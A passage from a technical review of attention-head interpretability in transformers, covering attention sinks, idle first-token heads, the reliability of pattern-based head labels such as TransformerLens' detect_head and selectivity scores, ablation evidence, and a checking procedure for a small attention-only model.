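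Peng and colleagues found one that uses the causal mask. Position 0 sees only itself, so a head's output there is a single value vector. Later positions average several different vectors, and such an average tends to be shorter. If all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an expected cosine similarity of a², the expected squared length of the output is

a² + (1 − a²) Σ p_s²

where p_s are the attention weights. The sum Σ p_s² is always 1 at position 0 and is smaller wherever the attention is spread out. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the length of the first attention layer's output fell from .87 at position 0 to .59 at position 64. MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference into a large vector with a nearly constant direction, which later heads can find on any text.

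This would explain why, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when the input is the first token repeated. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector, so nothing distinguishes position 0 from the copies after it.

Peng and colleagues measured how such repetition affects predictions on the ordinary text that follows. Starting with eight BOS tokens instead of one raised the loss of Llama 3.2 1B from 3.22 to 3.92. Without BOS, repeating the first ordinary token eight times raised it from 3.32 to 3.66. They conclude that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on the BOS embedding. The rise in loss is weaker evidence that models need the sink, because a text with eight identical opening tokens is unusual in other ways too. Removing BOS nearly eliminated Mistral 7B's sink but slightly lowered its loss, from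 2.44 to 2.39, which suggests that the model doesn't need the sink. In the Llama models, the sink was back to nearly full strength by the third layer.

### Which explanations fit a model without MLPs or LayerNorm

None of these studies trained a model without MLPs, so we can only infer how their findings apply to ARENA's model. The two circuits cannot exist there in full, since both rely on MLPs to amplify the signal from position 0. A large vector at position 0 could even make it harder for a head to be idle. An idle head needs the value it reads from there to be small, and without LayerNorm to rescale the vector, a larger vector would tend to produce a larger value.

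ARENA's model has simpler ways to find position 0. BOS has its own embedding, and the position vectors go straight into the keys. In the similar two-layer model that comes with TransformerLens, token embeddings alone were enough to send virtually all of one head's attention to BOS. Guo and colleagues found something similar in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, before any MLP has acted. In that layer's clearest sink head, the queries matched only the BOS key well, and the BOS value vector was already close to zero. Unlike ARENA's model, Llama normalizes its inputs, so the parallel is incomplete.

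Of the explanations for attention sinks, the resting-place account applies most easily to toy transformers. It requires a softmax, a BOS token with a small u_0, and another route to a good prediction. In the Bigram-Backcopy model, the MLP was that route. In an attention-only model, the direct path from a token's embedding to the output and the other heads could fill that role. Over-mixing is a less likely cause because it can't build up much over two layers.

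### Zeroing the heads that look idle

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well the first-token score identifies idle heads. They count a head as inactive on a given input if zeroing its output does not hurt the model's performance. They tried twelve scores for finding such heads, including the first-token score and others based on value vectors or on the length of the head's output vector. For each input, they zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold, and they measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

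Across 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using the first-token score to choose heads allowed an average of 4.61% of them to be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best of eleven other scores allowed 12.18%, though choosing the best score separately for each model inflates that average. In three models the first-token score did slightly better than all eleven, but in OLMo-2 7B Instruct it allowed only 1.46%, compared with 19.54% for the best other score.

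The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. It ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. This is close to the check above, except that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output before applying the output matrix. Their score also catches heads that the first-token score misses, such as one that divides its attention among several tokens with short value vectors.

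The output-length threshold also varied less between datasets than the first-token threshold. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct required a first-token threshold of .077 on MMLU but .265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The output-length threshold was .457 on one and .435 on the other.

For a toy model, loss is a better measure of damage than multiple-choice accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the model ranks a different answer highest, so predictions can get worse in ways that raise the loss but leave accuracy unchanged.

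## How far a label based on attention patterns can be trusted

Whether a head gets a label depends partly on the choice of formula, threshold and text, not just on the head itself. Even a label that stays the same under different choices may not predict how removing the head would affect the model.

### One head, four scores

ARENA's detector averages a few cells. The TransformerLens function `detect_head` compares the whole attention pattern A with a template T, a matrix of the same size with a 1 in each cell where the ideal head would attend and a 0 everywhere else. TransformerLens offers two measures of the match, with sums over all cells:

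mul = Σ A·T / Σ A

abs = 1 − (1/n) Σ |A − T|

The default, "mul", is the share of the head's attention that falls on the template. "abs" runs from −1 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. The previous-token head from the four-token example gets a different score from each formula:

| Previous-token score | Example head | Flawless head |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | .767 | 1 |
| "mul" | .575 | .75 |
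| "mul" without BOS | .778 | 1 |
| "abs" | .4 | .75 |

The simple mean divides the sum of the three previous-token cells by 3, but "mul" divides it by 4, the total attention in the pattern. That total includes row 0, which has no previous token, so even a perfect previous-token head scores only 0.75 on a text this short.

For the previous-token template, "mul" determines "abs", so "abs" is not an independent test. If a head puts weight w on the right cell of a row, it differs from the template by 1 − w in that cell and by a total of 1 − w in the row's other cells. Adding up the rows gives abs = 2·mul − (1 − 1/n). The two measures therefore rank previous-token heads identically, but on a long text a threshold of 0.4 requires about 40% of the attention to be on the previous token under "mul" and about 70% under "abs".

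"abs" is more useful with fractional templates, such as one with .5 on the current token and .5 on the previous one. With this template, a head that splits its attention evenly between the two tokens in every row scores close to 1, while a head that alternates between them from row to row scores close to 0. The simple averages do not distinguish these heads.

The function has built-in templates only for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. The user can supply an identity matrix to detect current-token heads, or a matrix with ones in column 0 to detect first-token heads. With either matrix, the "mul" score equals the average attention to the target token. The built-in induction template scores heads differently from ARENA's induction score because "mul" also counts attention in the first copy of a repeated sequence, where there is nothing to match. On BOS plus two copies of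 a 50-token block, a perfect induction head scores 50/101, or about 0.5, instead of 1.

The option `exclude_bos` suits a head that splits its attention between BOS and the previous token, but it can also make a nearly idle head look specialised. Suppose a head puts .95 of its attention on BOS, .04 on the previous token and .01 elsewhere. With BOS excluded, "mul" gives a score of .04/.05 = .8. "abs" does not rescale the remaining attention, so its score stays close to 0 on a long text. When using this option with "mul", printing the weight on BOS next to the score helps identify such heads.

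The source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) reproduces as of April 2026, contains two traps:

- If the caller passes a list of prompts together with a built-in template, the function calls itself on each prompt without passing on the other options. It then scores every head with "mul" and no exclusions, whatever the caller asked for, and gives no warning.
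- Under "mul", the exclusions write zeros directly into the attention pattern. If the caller supplied a cache, those zeros stay in it. After one call with `exclude_bos=True`, every head scored in that call has a first-token score of 0 in the same cache.

Looping over the prompts and letting the function build its own cache avoids both:

```python
scores = torch.stack([
    detect_head(model, text, "previous_token_head",
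                exclude_bos=True, error_measure="abs")
    for text in texts
]).mean(0)
```

### Changing the position, the threshold or the definition

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, May 2026) uses a more elaborate detector with six classes: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (current-token) and local, which covers attention two to five positions back. For each class, Xu divides the attention on the target positions by a baseline and calls the ratio selectivity. A head gets the class with its highest selectivity, if that selectivity exceeds 30.

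Xu's selectivity baseline is almost certainly the average attention that the head itself pays to positions other than the targets, although the printed formula sets it at 1/(T − k) for a text of T tokens with k targets. Attention cannot exceed 1, so under the printed formula no selectivity on the 256-token test sequences could exceed 255. Xu reports 27,776 for a previous-token head in a 124-million-parameter model, and almost 10⁸ for one in EleutherAI's Pythia 1B. Xu also mentions that some baseline values were too small for 16-bit numbers, which would make no sense for a fixed 1/(T − k).

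With a measured baseline, a head that puts weight w on a single target has a selectivity of roughly 255·w/(1 − w). The huge selectivities are less impressive in this light, because a weight of .99 gives about 25,000 and .9999 gives 2.5 million. The thresholds are also loose. A head reaches a selectivity of 30 with only about 11% of its attention on the target, and 100 with 28%.

The ratio also rises when a head puts little attention on the remaining positions, regardless of how much it puts on the target. Xu (*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, June 2026) ranked the heads of Pythia 1B by attention to the current token. The top head put only 7% of its attention there and 91% on the previous token. It ranked first because it put almost no attention on the other positions, which raised its ratio.

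At the threshold of 30, most heads in models of this size count as first-token heads, and a label that fits three quarters of a model's heads does little to distinguish them. The June paper gives 54% for Pythia 1B and, for two other open models, 68% for OLMoE 1B-7B and 78% for OLMo 1B. The May paper puts OLMoE and Pythia 410M at 70% or more, but the June table has 68% and 58%.

Xu first assigned classes from a single row of the pattern, position 255, and then repeated the test at positions 50, 100, 150 and 200. In the 124M model, 11 of 14 current-token heads (79%) and 7 of 9 previous-token heads (78%) kept their label at all five positions. Most of the changes were between these two classes. These rates may not apply to heads in general, because Xu drew these heads from the 30 whose outputs had varied most over training. ARENA's scores don't depend on a single position, because they average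 over a whole diagonal.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) labelled the 1,088 heads of five Pythia models on a copying task, using thresholds of .20 for previous-token attention, .30 for first-token (BOS) attention and .15 for induction. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7 and 35% of the labels. With the thresholds fixed, 77 to 87% of the labels agreed across repeated draws. In Pythia 1B, the paper's detector labelled 56% of heads as first-token heads and Xu's labelled 54%, but in Pythia 160M the shares were 57% and 43%.

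Two definitions of an induction head, the standard one and one that actually measures the duplicate-token pattern, give the same label for 86.9% of heads. This is weak evidence that they identify the same induction heads, because most heads are not induction heads under either definition. The duplicate-token definition labels only about 27 heads as induction heads, while 100 heads show the standard pattern. If the two groups had no head in common, the labels could still agree for about 88% of all heads.

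Published labels can change too. GPT-2 small's best-known labels come from research on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the scores and replaced head 0.10, one of the three duplicate-token heads, with head 0.5, which had the highest score.

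### What the model loses without the labelled heads

The previous-token label predicts well that induction will be lost when the heads are zeroed as a group. Xu gave three models 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end, and measured how often each model's top prediction was B. The table shows this accuracy after zeroing all heads with a previous-token selectivity of at least 100 (eight or nine heads), all heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50 (three or four), or random heads from the same layers.

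| Accuracy, % | Intact | No previous-token heads | No induction heads | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The direction of the effect is clear in all three models, but the numbers are small. OLMo's 1% is 20 sequences out of 2,000. Xu lists the same random results for both groups, so the control for the previous-token heads may have removed only three or four heads instead of eight or nine. A single random set is also not enough of a control, because results vary a lot between sets. In a related test on Pythia 1B, one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and eight further sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%.

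A single head can matter much less than its group. In the 124M model, zeroing any one of three previous-token heads lowered induction accuracy by at most one percentage point, while zeroing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten.

The label is a poor guide on other tasks. In the June study, Xu mean-ablated the previous-token heads and tested the same three models on indirect object identification, naming a year later than a given one, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

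| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Later year | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Who lives where | −6 | −32 | −38 |

Heads with the same label are thus essential to a task in one model and hinder it in another. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, which use only part of their MLP weights for each token, rely especially on previous-token heads, but this remains a guess because the study included only one such model.

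Removing OLMo's five strongest current-token heads, all in layer 0, lowered performance on sequences such as days or months by 81 points. Removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered it by 58 points on average, so most of the damage may come from disturbing that layer. This matters for a toy model in which half the heads are in layer 0.

The first-token label does not reliably mark idle heads either. For the city task, Xu selected the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most to the city in question, and four of them had first-token as their main class. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. In OLMo, all five heads selected this way were first-token heads. Removing them one at a time hurt performance for three heads, helped for one and made almost no difference for the last.

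A small drop in performance after a head is ablated does not prove that its label is wrong, because other heads may compensate. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much better models predict a block of 128 random tokens when it is repeated. Wang then separately mean-ablated the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour and, for comparison, a larger "community" containing at least four of those five. An algorithm had found this community from the weights alone by grouping heads that seem able to read each other's output.

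| Share of the gain from repetition destroyed, % | Five induction heads | Whole community (heads) | Random set of the community's size, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 94.7 (30) | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 93.4 (47) | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 108.5 (184) | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 101.3 (32) | 97.1 |

A value above 100% means that the second copy is harder to predict than the first. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads that look most like induction heads changes little, but removing the community around them eliminates nearly all of the effect. GPT-Neo's 63.7% is weak evidence for the label, because removing a random set of 32 heads from that model eliminates almost all of the effect.

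Induction scores also only partly predict which heads matter on realistic tasks. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) compared the 20 heads with the highest induction scores to the 20 that mattered most in activation patching on arithmetic problems. The lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model, five in a Llama model and two in a Qwen model, the last being close to the number expected by chance.

### What the head writes

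A pattern score leaves out the OV circuit, which is a large omission for induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) classifies a head in Llama 3.1 8B as an induction head only if it is in the top 5% both for attending to the right token and for raising that token's probability. The attention test alone would select about 51 of the model's 1,024 heads, but only seven pass both tests. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a score based only on attention was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction than one that included the head's output.

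The natural way to check a previous-token label is to test whether later heads can read what the head writes. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this in the two-layer TransformerLens model by comparing the directions in which each of the top two previous-token heads writes with the directions from which each of the top two induction heads builds its keys. Both previous-token heads had a large overlap with the top induction head and a small overlap with the second. The composition score that Elhage and colleagues used identified only one of the two pairs with large overlap.

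The second induction head behaves like an induction head on repeated text, but this measure gives no evidence that it gets its keys from either previous-token head. "Induction head" can mean a head that shows the behaviour or one that works by the textbook mechanism, and an attention score is evidence only of the behaviour.

### Heads with more than one job

A detector that gives each head only its best label ignores the head's other behavior. In Pythia 410M, Xu found that head 11.14 has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. It would count as a first-token head, but zeroing it alone halved the model's induction accuracy. When Xu instead included every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, whatever its main class, the list of induction heads grew to eleven, and zeroing them all reduced accuracy from 3.7% to 0.

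Some second labels matter less because they describe only a small share of a head's attention. Head 4.1 in Pythia 1B passes the selectivity threshold of 30 for four classes, with 1,433 for the first token, 73 for the previous token, 70 for the current token and 39 for local attention. If the four ratios share a baseline, the previous token gets only a twentieth of the attention that BOS gets, so at most about 5% of the total. This is obvious from the raw attention weights but not from the selectivities.

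A head can also perform different functions on different prompts, as head 1.4 seems to do in ARENA's model. In Pythia 1B, head 4.4 was the strongest induction head on random tokens, but it was not among the five heads that attended most to the relevant digits in the later-year task.

### A checking procedure

Pattern scores are still a good place to start. Computing them takes one run of the model per text, with no labelled data or theory of the task, and a low threshold misses little. In five models, Xu found that an induction selectivity threshold of 2 kept every head that scored 10 or more and left only 21 to 38% of the heads for closer study. This saving hardly matters in a toy model with 24 heads, where ablating each head takes only 24 extra runs and the scores are mainly useful for guessing what each head might be doing.

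Four checks catch most of the errors described above:

1. Score every head on several texts, including ordinary prose of at least fifty tokens and repeated random blocks of different lengths. Keep all the scores for each head, not just the highest.
2. Replace the second block with new random tokens. The stripe of an induction head should disappear. The scores of previous-token heads should barely change.
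3. Look at what the head writes. An induction head should raise the probability of the token it attends to, a later head should be able to read the output of a previous-token head, and an idle first-token head should have a short output.
4. Ablate the head, alone and together with others that have the same label, and compare the rise in loss with that from other heads in the same layer. For heads 1.4 and 1.10, the other ten heads in the layer form 45 pairs, few enough to test them all instead of drawing a random sample.
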